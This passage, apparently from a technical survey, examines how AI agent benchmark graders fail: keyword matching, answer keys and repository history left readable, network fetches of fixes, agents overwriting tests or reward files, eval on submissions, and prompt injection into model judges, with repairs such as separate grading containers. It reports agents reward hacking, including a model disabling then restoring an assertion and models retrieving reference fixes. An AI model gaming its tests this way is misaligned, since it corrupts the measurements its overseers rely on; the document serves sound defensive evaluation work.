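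Language models also write graders that search for keywords. Zhang and colleagues describe a task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a bank's agent must verify a customer's identity before handling a card application. OpenCode, running GLM-5.2, wrote a grader that accepted either a new verification record in the bank's database or a conversation in which the customer's messages contained any item from a list of personal details and the agent's messages contained any listed word, such as "verify" or "identity". Zhang and colleagues then removed only the verification call from a correct attempt. The official grader rejected the result, but OpenCode's accepted it because the customer had still given a date of birth. The grader that Veritas wrote accepted only the database record. Under Veritas's instructions, if a database can show whether something happened, the conversation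 may not overrule it.

Searching source code for patterns has the same weakness. The survival-analysis grader in Agents' Last Exam looks for five patterns in the agent's script, and a single line of dead code (code that never runs) can satisfy it. Matching text patterns can't show whether a line runs, so the grader also has to run the script.

Credit for listing everything can also hide in a formula. Another grader in Agents' Last Exam judges a list of genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. Such lists usually receive two scores:

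precision = correct genes listed / all genes listed

recall = correct genes listed / all correct genes

Suppose that 200 of 20,000 genes are correct and a submission lists all 20,000. Its recall is 100% but its precision is only 1%, so a grader needs to measure both. The grader in question computes precision over only the correct genes, so including the 19,800 wrong ones doesn't lower the measured precision.

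### Comparing only part of the result

Zhang and colleagues found these faults with the help of a language model that read the graders' code. It also found a grader that checks a data-processing task by comparing five aggregate counts. The task includes assigning transactions to customers, but assigning every transaction to "unknown customer" leaves all five counts unchanged and still gets full marks. Matching transactions by identifier and comparing the customer on each one would fix this. Another grader, for a task on pricing financial options, never checks the exercise boundary, the price at which the holder should use the option early.

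A grader may also check only that the parts of a result agree with one another. If an agent computes a total in a spreadsheet and copies it into a slide, a check that the two numbers match will pass even if the total is wrong. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which builds long tasks spanning several applications, found that 76 of its 135 final graders referred only to values computed during the run. Its pipeline therefore ties a grader's checks to values from the reference solution before using the grader.

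The problem takes another form in mathematics, when a task asks for any object with certain properties. There may be many right answers, so the grader must test the properties themselves. Suppose the task is to find a round trip through six towns. On such a route, every town is directly connected to exactly two others. This is also true of two separate loops of three towns, so a grader that checks one town at a time will wrongly accept them. *ComBench* (2026), whose pipeline generates Python graders for olympiad combinatorics problems, requires these graders to reject objects that meet only such local conditions. A language model then helps check that each grader still tests the claim in the original problem.

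*MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of similar problems, tested its graders in two ways. The people who wrote the problems also wrote functions that produce valid objects, and unit tests checked both these functions and the graders. The team also gave a language model the solution to each problem and confirmed that its answer passed. This second test is good at finding confusing format instructions and false rejections, but it cannot find a false pass, since every answer is meant to be correct.

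### Changes that nobody asked for

A correct attempt makes the requested change and leaves everything else alone. Specialists in program specification call the first requirement the postcondition and the second the frame condition. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether two benchmarks enforce the frame condition.

In AppWorld, agents use simulated everyday apps. One task is to request money from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner, and the reference solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so that one coworker received two. The tests compared each new request with the expected share, but they matched requests by recipient, roughly like this:

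```python
found = {r.receiver: r.amount for r in new_requests}
assert found == expected
```

A Python dictionary holds one entry per name, so the duplicate and the original end up as a single entry. Duplicates passed in all six tasks built from two templates, this one and one that adds songs to a queue. The tests caught the repetition in three other templates where it changed the data. With an added check on the number of new records, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still accepted all six correct runs.

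Such duplicates are plausible because agents often retry an action when they cannot tell whether it worked. In 29 of AppWorld's failed baseline runs, the agent made the same payment request twice. A run with a duplicate earns the same reward as a clean run, so training neither encourages nor corrects the habit.

In WorkArena, agents fill in forms in a browser. A script on the page detects changes to fields outside the task and sets a flag, but submitting the form loads a new page, which erases the flag. When Abrich called the grader once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. Calling it after every field caught many of these cases, but it still passed all eight runs in which the extra field was a text or reference field and the agent filled it in last. Storing the flag outside the page fixed this.

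Abrich wrote the unwanted changes by hand after reading the graders, so these figures show that the gaps exist but don't measure how common they are. The two graders did much better on the postcondition. Abrich also planted missing work and wrong values, and the graders passed none of them.

A general repair is to compare the entire state before and after the attempt and reject any difference that the task does not require. But applications also change timestamps and logs, so someone has to decide which differences are harmless. A check that compares only part of the state misses changes elsewhere. In one of Abrich's archived runs, an agent added the right songs but also started playing music, and both the original and repaired tests accepted the run.

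### Model judges inside graders

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter way to catch extra changes. Its benchmark simulates a smartphone, and its grader checks every state-changing action against a list prepared by human annotators. The number of calls to each tool must match, so a duplicate message would fail. Identifiers must match exactly, but a language model judges whether texts such as emails are equivalent, because their wording can vary.

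When the team used an early version of this grader as a reward, the agent learned to exploit the judge in search tasks, where only the final answer to the user counts. The agent inserted strings of increasingly complex code into its answer, and the judge accepted wrong answers. The team fixed this by adding a check on the style of the answer, which is the same for every task. On 450 hand-labeled attempts, the published grader agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging whole attempts alone. The exact checks probably explain much of the higher agreement, since they leave the judge only the text to decide.

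Judges are also poor at applying arithmetic rules. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, uses one model to judge all its tasks, with a prompt that allows numbers to be off by up to 5%. Zhang and colleagues gave it numbers off by 4%, and it wrongly failed them on 100 of 500 tasks. With numbers off by 6%, it wrongly passed 40. Here the model should only find the number in the answer, and ordinary code should compare it with the right answer.

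### Scores for a constant answer

The total score can be misleading even when every comparison is right, if most of the test cases have the same answer. Zarov and colleagues call the score earned by always giving that answer a constant-answer floor. In one of their environments, agents had to write a graphics driver, which must compile shaders, small programs that run on a graphics chip. In 93% of the visible compilation tests, the correct result is a compilation failure. The three best submissions scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from a compiler that always reported failure. The best honest driver scored 0.37. In another environment, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. Printing "error" for every program earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the score that this method earned.

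An agent can also give a constant answer by doing nothing. Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline does not allow anyone to change, so the correct result is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did.

The repair is to subtract the credit that guessing would earn. For tests with two possible outcomes, Zarov and colleagues use Youden's J, named after the statistician William Youden:

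J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1

This is the J by which Gupta and Joshi rate graders, but here the grader uses it to rate a submission. Suppose that there are 100 shaders, of which 7 are valid and 93 should fail to compile:

| Driver | Valid shaders accepted | Invalid shaders rejected | Share correct | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports failure | 0 of 7 | 93 of 93 | 93% | 0 |
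| Always reports success | 7 of 7 | 0 of 93 | 7% | 0 |
| Honest but imperfect | 5 of 7 | 80 of 93 | 85% | 0.57 |

The first driver beats the honest one on the share of correct results but scores 0 on J. Random guessing also scores 0 on average. A driver that reports failure with probability q, regardless of the shader, accepts on average a share 1 − q of the valid shaders and rejects a share q of the invalid ones, and these shares add up to 1.

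Multiplying the two shares instead gives a constant answer zero, but it still gives a coin flip ½ × ½, or a quarter of the credit. One of Zarov and colleagues' cryptography environments used this formula, and they calculated that a coin-flipping program would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as an incomplete but genuine implementation.

J is noisy when one kind of case is rare. With only seven valid shaders, each one is worth a seventh of a point, and the J of a driver that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.2. In a group of eight attempts, such a driver could easily outscore a weak driver that actually checks the shaders, so the grader needs more valid shaders as well as a better formula.

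A trivial answer can earn a high score even when the task isn't a guess between two outcomes. In a chemistry environment, the agent was given the product of a reaction and had to name the ingredients, and the grader measured how similar its answer was to the true ingredients. A product closely resembles its ingredients, so handing back the product scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. Zarov and colleagues recommend testing every grader with trivial submissions, such as empty output and constant answers, and requiring that they score about zero. For scores on a continuous scale, they also recommend setting the zero point at what a trivial answer earns. In the chemistry environment, this would give most honest wrong answers zero too, so the repair works only if the model can already beat the trivial answer sometimes.

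## Where can the agent read the answer key?

The repaired monthly-totals grader reads the correct totals from `data/expected.json`, in the same folder as the orders. An agent that lists the folder to find the orders will see that file too, and if it copies the file to `output/totals.json`, it gets full marks. The copied totals are correct, so a better comparison would not help, and strictly speaking this is not a false pass. But the agent has skipped the work that the task is meant to train.

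Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call reading the answer key "solution contamination". They write for CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST. Their other category, "grader gaming", covers submissions that score well without doing what the task intended. They count both as cheating because each exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it. NIST's *Background* to the study adds that the model's intentions do not matter. For example, an agent that opens `expected.json` only to check its own sums still spoils the measurement.

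### Files left in the workspace

Answer keys end up where the agent can read them because it is convenient to save them with the task's data. For example, a script that generates 1,000 orders can also compute their totals and save them beside the orders. The usual tests of a new task do not catch this, because the reference solution still passes and a null submission still fails.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits ten agent benchmarks and lists the agent's access to the answers as a main flaw of two, WebArena and the machine-learning benchmark MLE-Bench. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, in which the container held both the reference solution and the hidden tests. The agent ran the hidden tests, confirmed that its files were identical to the reference files, and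 submitted them.

Harbor's documented folder format keeps the tests out of the container until grading. But *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) warns that the agent can generally read anything the container's recipe copies or generates, so one line that copies the whole task folder exposes the tests. Some pipelines try to prevent leaks by instructing the model that writes the tasks. The prompt in *Meta-Task* (2026) forbids copying the solution or the tests into the container image and asks that setup scripts be deleted after use. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes prompts that tell the model not to reveal the solution in the task text. Such instructions probably help, but somebody still has to inspect the finished container.

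*unix-ctf* (2026) presents a pipeline that does so automatically. In its tasks, an agent must find a secret string that a model-written script has hidden in a Unix system. The pipeline searches every file and rejects the task if the string appears in plain text. Searching for suspicious words works less well. For *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a scan of seven tasks produced 348 hits, and a human reader found no real leak among them. One of the flagged phrases was "ground truth", which agents had used for their own test cases. Searching for the answer itself, however, misses a key that has been rounded, compressed or encoded.

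Even when a task is sound, the agent's own software can expose the answer key. The Terminal-Bench team removed one company's agent from its leaderboard because the agent's setup uploaded each task's tests folder. The company said this was an accident caused by how it had ported its testing code.

Environments can keep hidden tests from the agent by adding them only at submission. Several environments that Zarov and colleagues audited had originally left their tests within the agent's reach. The repaired versions put the tests in a randomly chosen folder when the agent submits its work, then delete them afterwards. A process the agent left running could still read the tests during grading, so a separate container is safer. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark in which agents remove obsolete code, restores its hidden tests only in such a container. It also gives all visible files the same timestamp,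 since a recent timestamp could reveal where the pipeline had inserted the obsolete code.

For the monthly totals, the smallest repair is to move `expected.json` to a folder that the agent's container never includes. The grader can also do without a stored key and add up the orders itself:

```python
import csv
from collections import defaultdict
from decimal import Decimal

def expected_totals(orders_file):
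    totals = defaultdict(Decimal)
    with open(orders_file, newline="") as f:
        for row in csv.DictReader(f):
            totals[row["date"][:7]] += Decimal(row["amount"])
    return {month: float(total) for month, total in totals.items()}

def grade(workspace, private):
    expected = expected_totals(f"{private}/orders.csv")
    # the checks on output/totals.json follow as before
```

Here `private` is a folder outside the agent's container, with its own copy of the orders. The grader must not use the copy in the workspace, because the agent can change it. The grader's code also has to stay private, since anyone who can run `expected_totals` can get the answer.

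### Repository history

Many coding tasks come from bugs that a real project has already fixed. A pipeline downloads the project's repository and sets the files back to the commit, or saved version, just before the fix. The download includes the project's whole history by default, so the fix is on the agent's disk. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents, found that the main branch in its containers was typically thousands of commits ahead of the version the agent was supposed to repair.

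Pipelines that create their own bugs can leak in the same way. Zarov and colleagues found that SWE-smith, a collection of tasks built from such bugs, left each bug as an uncommitted change, so an agent could use version control to see the bug and undo it. In 519 of the 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, about a fifth, the finished implementation was still on the main branch.

Before adding defenses, Du and colleagues found agents reading the repository history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, presumably runs. Reading history is not always cheating, since programmers consult it to learn why code looks the way it does. In *Arctic-SWE*, though, the behavior became more common with training. Over one whole run with a 9-billion-parameter model, 39% of attempts used a command that reached past the task's commit, with the share rising from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The behavior added 0.30 to mean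 reward. Rerunning the model in a clean container can correct a benchmark score, but a model that has learned to look up the fix needs retraining.

The usual repair is to rebuild the repository with a single commit that contains only the starting state. Du and colleagues do this while the agent works and restore the history before grading. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) explains that deleting the branches that point to later commits is not enough, because the commits stay in the repository's database and anyone with their identifiers can retrieve them. That study also deleted the leftover commits, and aborted 12 runs because a check found that some remained. In five other runs, the agent looked up *older* commits that touched a file changed by the fix, which the cleaning could not remove. A single-commit repository prevents this too, but it also removes history that an agent might use legitimately.

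Cleaning can fail without anyone noticing. *Arctic-SWE* let cleaning fail silently so that a slow clean-up would not end a run, and one earlier run went 240 steps without the protection. A check for remaining branches and remote links exposed the problem. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) traces a similar gap to code that cleaned only Python repositories. After a full clean-up, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 affected tasks, and the largest drop was 8.0 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7.

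### Feedback and error messages

In Zarov and colleagues' audit, the most common leak was an environment returning some form of the reference to the agent. This happened in 60 of the 147 environments, and what they returned ranged from the names of hidden tests to the scoring criteria or the full answer. By comparison, 14 environments had recoverable solutions or graders that relied on files the agent could change. The audit does not record who wrote the graders.

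Good programming habits probably explain many of these leaks. A helpful test reports what it wanted:

```python
assert result[month] == total, f"{month}: expected {total}, got {result[month]}"
```

A custom failure message that includes the expected total helps a programmer find the bug faster, but an agent that sees it can copy the total. Even without a custom message, pytest prints both sides of a failed comparison. Environments also show the agent error messages so that it can retry, or give it a whole result object as text, including fields meant for the training system. In SWE-rebench V2, a collection of coding tasks, every failed submission returned the name and status of each hidden test. A name such as `test_refunds_reduce_total` would reveal that refunds must reduce the total.

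This matters only if the agent can continue its attempt after seeing the message. The fix is to keep the details in a private log, and the repaired environments return only correctness, scores and counts. An agent that sees its score can still work out answers over many submissions by changing one month at a time and keeping whatever raises the score. Limiting the number of graded submissions reduces this risk, and 48 of the environments now use software that stops repeated submissions from being graded again.

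### Answers the agent can compute

Sometimes the workspace contains a tool that produces the answer, rather than the answer itself. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, agents had to write a C compiler. The container included gcc, an existing C compiler, because the task needed parts of it. One agent ran gcc on the visible test programs, saved the outputs and submitted them as a lookup table.

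The grader already tested for this by running altered copies of the programs, but it changed only names and spacing. The agent's table ignored both, so the agent matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. Rewriting constants and adding redundant parentheses or empty statements made the table miss 98.6% of the programs. Generating new programs for each grading fixes the problem completely. In another environment, an agent told to write a parser for Markdown, a text format, copied a library that came with the Go programming language.

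If a script generates synthetic data for both the visible and the hidden cases from a fixed random seed, an agent that finds the script can regenerate the hidden cases. Deleting the script helps, but drawing a new seed at grading time also protects the hidden cases if a copy of the script remains.

### Public copies on the network

A task based on a public project usually has a public solution. Pipelines often leave the network open because setup requires downloading packages, and agents may need to download them too. Before adding defenses, Du and colleagues measured a 1.9% incidence of agents downloading the reference fix.

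Closing one route can push agents to another. Zarov and colleagues found that after the history was removed from OpenSWE, another collection of coding tasks, agents fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58 and the rest averaged 0.05, so about 87% of all the reward went to sessions with a fetch. In SWE-rebench V2, network fetches accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

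Estimates of how often agents do this vary widely. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's older logs and attributed successful solutions to contamination in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The agents had looked up published walkthroughs or newer versions of the code. Grader gaming, a different kind of cheating, reached 4.8% on another security benchmark. Hamin and Edelman call the rates lower bounds, and CAISI adds that unsuccessful attempts at cheating were much more common.

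Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports far higher rates for a newer model. Jain, who works on the coding tool Cursor, had a language model review 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. Opus 4.8 found the fix on the web in 57% of all runs and in the repository history in 9%. With both routes closed, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The 14-point drop is much smaller than the share of tasks with a retrieved fix, so Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved most of those tasks without retrieving it.

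Blocking the network completely is the simplest fix, but it makes some honest solutions fail. *Arctic-SWE* excluded nine SWE-bench Verified tasks because their tests needed the internet. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI describes running coding evaluations fully offline but allowing package installation and selected sites for security tasks.

An allow-list needs care because package registries also distribute fixes. Go's public registry serves later commits of a task's own repository, so Zarov and colleagues block that repository and its copies before allowing the rest. Their system permits wider access during setup and tightens the rules before the agent's first command. Enforcement has to happen outside the container because, as *Arctic-SWE* notes, a model can unset the variables that direct traffic through a proxy.

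The declared rules may also differ from the ones in force. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports a set of experiments whose task files specified network isolation, but 19 preparation scripts had switched the network setting back to public. A later review of 5,314 attempts found 455 commands aimed at the original projects. Of these commands, 21 fetched something, and the graders had marked 13 of the attempts involved as solved. The team now applies an allow-list to the running container and voids any attempt with a confirmed fetch.

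### Answers the model remembers

A model may have seen the answer before the task begins. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the fixes and could have revealed details in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but Jain found a lot of retrieval from the web on that benchmark.

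File permissions and network rules can't remove what a model learned in pre-training. In a cricket-betting environment, Zarov and colleagues saw bets win 61.8% of the time when a well-calibrated market implied 57.5%, which is consistent with the model remembering results. For a catastrophe insurance simulator, they altered the historical storms so that the model could not recognize the season. The answers to newly invented tasks, such as the totals of 1,000 fictional orders, have never been published, but a model may have seen the answers to tasks that a pipeline builds from public repositories.

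## When does a grader trust what the agent can change?

An agent that can read the answer key in its workspace can usually overwrite it too. Suppose it writes twelve zeros to both `data/expected.json` and `output/totals.json`. A monthly-totals grader that compares the two files will return true, which is a false pass because the totals are wrong, whereas copying the key would have produced correct totals.

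Security engineers use the term "trust boundary" for the line between what an outsider can control and what a system relies on. For a grader, the outsider is the agent, and the agent's side of the line is agent-writable state, meaning the files, processes, databases and messages that the agent can change before or during grading. The grader has to read the submission from this state in order to judge it, but it is a mistake to take anything else from there, such as the right answer, the tests, the programs that run them or the record of the result.

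The part of the system that an agent can change is often larger than it looks. In the environments that Zarov and colleagues audited, agents have administrator rights in their sandbox, or isolated workspace, and can replace almost any file in it, including the compiler, the system libraries and the program the platform uses to run its own commands.

### References and tests the agent can overwrite

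One of those environments asks agents for mathematical proofs, which a program checks. Zarov and colleagues do not say who wrote this checker. The proofs rely on definitions that the agent must not change, so the checker took a fingerprint of them, a short code that changes when the underlying text changes. But the fingerprint covered only the type of each definition, not its body. The type of a definition such as `is_prime` specifies that it takes a whole number and yields a statement about it, while the body specifies which statement. If an agent changed the body to a condition that every number meets, the fingerprint would stay the same, and the formal statement of a famous open problem about primes could become provable in one line.

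*AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark in the proof language Lean, describes a grader without this gap. It builds a new workspace from a trusted copy of the task and takes only one file and one folder from the agent. It then checks that the protected definitions still have the same types and values, that the theorems still state the same thing, and that the proofs use only permitted axioms.

In coding tasks, the tests are the obvious thing to overwrite. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) let agents edit the test files in 154 hard programming problems. On the 145 problems with unambiguous instructions, Codex with GPT-5 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 never changed them. Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro changed them before testing in one problem (0.7%) and deleted them after testing in 3.4%. The deletions were probably routine cleanup. All three models are more than a year old, so these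 rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Agents often edit test files for good reasons. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that 81.5% of agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified touched a test file. Many of the additions were useful, and the new tests caught 68.1% of the small bugs that the study planted in the patched code. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task asked for new tests. That study therefore screened for tampering by looking only for assertions removed from an existing test file, markers that skip a test, and code that passes the agent's version of the tests but fails the original one.

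An edit affects the grade only if it is still there when the grader runs. The audit rubric in *FrogNano* (2026) therefore separates edits to files that the grading system will overwrite from edits to unprotected files. Agents can also undo their own edits. *Truthgate* (2026) reports a pilot run in which a Claude Sonnet model disabled a failing assertion, ran the tests, restored the assertion and then passed by writing special cases into its solution. Comparing the test files before and after the run would not reveal the edit.

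The usual fix is to restore every official test just before grading, from a copy the agent can't access. This protects the tests, but not the way their results reach the grader.

### Results the agent could have written

Many graders end by writing a score to a file, which the training system then reads. Zarov and colleagues found a test runner that read a reward file the agent could have written beforehand. In an audit of ten agent benchmarks, described below, Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in FrontierSWE, a set of 17 programming tasks. If the grading script stops before it writes a score, the training system may read the agent's file instead. Deleting any old file before grading helps, but a process the agent left running could write it again. It is safer to record the score somewhere the agent's processes can't reach.

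SWE-bench has a less obvious version of this flaw. Its grading program applies the agent's patch in a container, restores the official test files and runs them. But it leaves any other files the patch added, which can include a configuration file that the test program loads automatically. Such a file can change the reported results. The grading program bases its verdict on the test log, so the verdict can be wrong even when every official test is correct and intact.

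*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system Amazon uses to run agents' workspaces, reports that an earlier agent used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests during training. The training program now leaves such files out of the patch. That works as long as somebody has thought of every file the test program might load.

A returned value can also mislead a grader, because many programming languages let an object define when it equals another object. A submission could return an object that counts as equal to everything. The strict grader in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) runs the submission in a separate process, converts the returned value to plain text and compares the text.

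### Submitted data that the grader executes

Python's `eval` function runs a piece of text as code. Programmers sometimes use it as a quick way to turn the text "[1, 2, 3]" into a list:

```python
result = eval(text)         # runs whatever the agent wrote
result = json.loads(text)   # only reads data
```

Wang and colleagues found `eval` in the grader for the database tasks of AgentBench, a general benchmark for agents. The grader executed any answer that looked like a list, so an answer could change the grader itself, including its verdicts on later tasks. Replacing `eval` with a parser that only reads data removes the problem.

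Model judges have a similar weakness because they receive the submission and their instructions as one text. WebArena inserts the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends, so the judge can mistake a sentence in the answer for part of the grading instructions. Clear markers around the answer help prevent this.

Plain data can also do damage. In *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026), coding agents converted benchmark tasks to a safer grading system. One converted grader reserved memory based on a number reported by the submission, so a huge number could have exhausted the grading machine's memory. A grader should check a value's size and range before using it.

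### Claims in the conversation

OpenCode's grader for the bank task, described earlier, relied on dialogue when it accepted a date of birth in place of a recorded identity check. Zhang and colleagues point out that the agent's own messages and actions are the easiest evidence to fake, since an agent can write that it has canceled a booking without canceling it. They added the rule that the database overrides the dialogue after seeing the same mistake in graders written by Codex, so the mistake isn't limited to one agent program. They haven't measured how common it is. Removing the set of instructions that contains the rule lowered agreement with the official verdicts on τ²-bench only slightly, by about as much as results can vary between runs of the same system.

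The best evidence that an agent sent a request is the log of the service that received it. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of general agent tasks, collects such logs along with a snapshot of the final files. Some duties, such as asking a customer for confirmation, leave no trace outside the conversation. For those, a transcript that the agent can't edit is good evidence of what the agent said, but not of what it did.

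Graders can also misread a trustworthy record. One checker in *Truthgate* treated the result of a chain of commands as the result of the tests, the same error as in the shell script with `tee`.

### How widespread the problem is

The broadest audit used BenchJack, a program by Wang and colleagues that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent maps how the grading works, looks for eight classes of flaw with some help from static-analysis tools, then builds and runs an attack. The attack must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

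The last column of the table counts the benchmarks, out of ten, in which each class was a main cause of the successful attack. Four benchmarks had two main causes.

| Class | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment or a process | 4 |
| 2. Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| 3. Remote code execution | The grader executes data that the agent supplied | 2 |
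| 4. Prompt injection | Text in the submission can steer a model judge | 0 |
| 5. Weak string matching | Common keywords or long lists satisfy the check | 1 |
| 6. Evaluation logic gaps | The checks pass without the property that the task requires | 1 |
| 7. Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on a log or result that the agent could influence | 4 |
| 8. Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not need | 0 |

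The classes overlap. Wang and colleagues use the SWE-bench flaw to illustrate the first class but count it under the seventh in their results.

BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, where the attack worked on every database task but not on all the others. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were comparatively few, but they tended to affect every task. Fixing dozens of bugs in individual graders may therefore barely reduce the number of hackable tasks. The audit does not record who wrote the graders, and its scores show what an attacker could achieve after studying the grading code, not how often agents cheat.

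Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark. Almost all of the original attacks stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable. Patching one file or command at a time doesn't help much when the grader runs in an environment the agent controls.

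### A separate place for grading

The more fundamental repair is to grade somewhere else. When the agent stops, the system copies a declared list of outputs into a new container, which already holds the original tests and tools, and leaves everything else behind. For the monthly totals, the list has one entry. The grader already computes the right totals from its private copy of the orders, so only the line that reads the submission changes:

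```python
# Before: the grader reads from the agent's workspace.
result = json.load(open(f"{workspace}/output/totals.json"))

# After: the agent supplies one file and nothing else.
result = json.load(open(f"{submission}/totals.json"))
```

Here `submission` is a folder in the new container that holds only the copied file. The copying step should accept only an ordinary file of reasonable size, because a link could point to one of the grader's own files.

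Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much this helps. They separated the grading of 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 155 from SETA, an automatically generated collection, and told Claude Opus 5 to get full marks without doing the tasks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, as judged by another model.

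| What the attacker knew | Terminal-Bench, shared | Terminal-Bench, separate | SETA, shared | SETA, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 69.9 | 30.1 | 90.1 | 62.8 |
| The task and eight published attack methods | 95.4 | 18.3 | 98.7 | 39.1 |
| The task and the grader's source code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 98.9 | 95.1 |

Honest attempts succeeded about as often as before. The published methods all rely on interfering with the grader's programs or files, so separation defeats most of them. It does almost nothing against an attacker that has read the grader's code, because running the same checks in a clean container doesn't fix the vacuous ones. Separation still matters for later repairs. After up to 15 rounds of attack and repair, attacks with the published methods succeeded in 5.2% of attempts with separation and 82.0% without it.

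Separation is also incomplete if the grader has to run the submission. Unlike a file of totals, a patch is code, and it can interfere with the tests once it runs in the new container. SplitBench, a system built by Houlamy and colleagues, therefore divides grading again. One environment runs the submission on the test inputs and reports the outputs. A trusted program elsewhere holds the expected answers and compares the outputs with them, so a submission that takes over the test environment still has to produce the right outputs.

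Coding agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from the coding benchmarks Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE to this design, at a median cost of about $10 each. SplitBench agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of agents' attempts. Of 429 prepared attacks, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none, but the conversions were required to reject those attacks. In a harder test, new attackers could read the grading code but not the answers. SplitBench blocked 75% of their attempts, and most of the rest exploited weak tests in the original tasks.

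A separate container limits what a submission can do, but an agent can still compile a forbidden interpreter or a table of answers into the program. Zarov and colleagues therefore rejected a separate container as a complete solution for tasks that require building a program from scratch. They also grade inside the agent's sandbox, so they monitor the sandbox from outside. Their server compares a list of the tools and graded files, including each file's last modification time, with a list made before the agent started. An agent could still hide its changes by replacing several of the programs that produce the list, though the team has not seen this happen.

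The new container also needs protection. Yan and colleagues found that, in an earlier version of Amazon's system, an unrelated container could run commands inside agents' sandboxes over the network. With the same access to a grading container, it could have changed a reward. Every command now requires a secret token.

Moving the tests can also make correct solutions fail. When Yan and colleagues ran the 500 reference patches of SWE-bench Verified under different conditions, 15 received different verdicts, 11 of them when outgoing network traffic was blocked. They therefore check each task's reference patch under the exact conditions that training will use.

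The list of outputs is easy to get wrong. Zeng and colleagues draft it by running the reference solution and noting which files change, and they usually include the whole working folder. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, including the whole folder brought the agent's altered tests into the clean container, so a repair limited the list to the one file that needed fixing. In a task that asked for an image-classification program, a shorter list left out a helper file. All 11 recorded solutions still passed, but a new, legitimate solution failed because it needed that file.

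## Why do graders reject correct solutions?

Repairs that stop false passes often cause false rejections, as the output list without the helper file did. The monthly-totals grader has the same problem. Its instruction asks for totals by month but does not say how to name the months. Only a comment in the original grader mentions the format "2025-01", so an agent that writes "January" has done everything the instruction asks. In each of these files, all twelve totals are right:

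| How the file records January | Original grader | Repaired grader |
|---|---|---|
| `"2025-01": 8210.40` | pass | pass |
| `"January": 8210.40` | fail | fail |
| `"January": "8210.40"`, with the total as text | pass | fail |
| A list entry with the month "January" and its total | pass | fail |

The original grader rejected the second file because the grader had no total for "January" and used 0 instead, so it counted the correct total as an error of 8,210.40. It passed the last two files by accident, because each raised an error that the exception handler discarded. Once the handler is repaired, the grader accepts only one way of naming the months. Running the grader on the reference solution would not reveal any of this if the solution uses the same format as the grader.

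The simplest repair is to add a sentence to the instruction: "Name the months like 2025-01 and write the totals as numbers." Accepting several formats is harder, because a function that converts "January" to "2025-01" must not do the same to "January 2024", and it needs a rule for files that contain both "Jan" and "January".

### Requirements the task never states

Tests from real projects often have this defect, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning with an exact two-sentence message. They settled the wording in a discussion that the agent cannot read, so an agent fails even if it makes the setting work.

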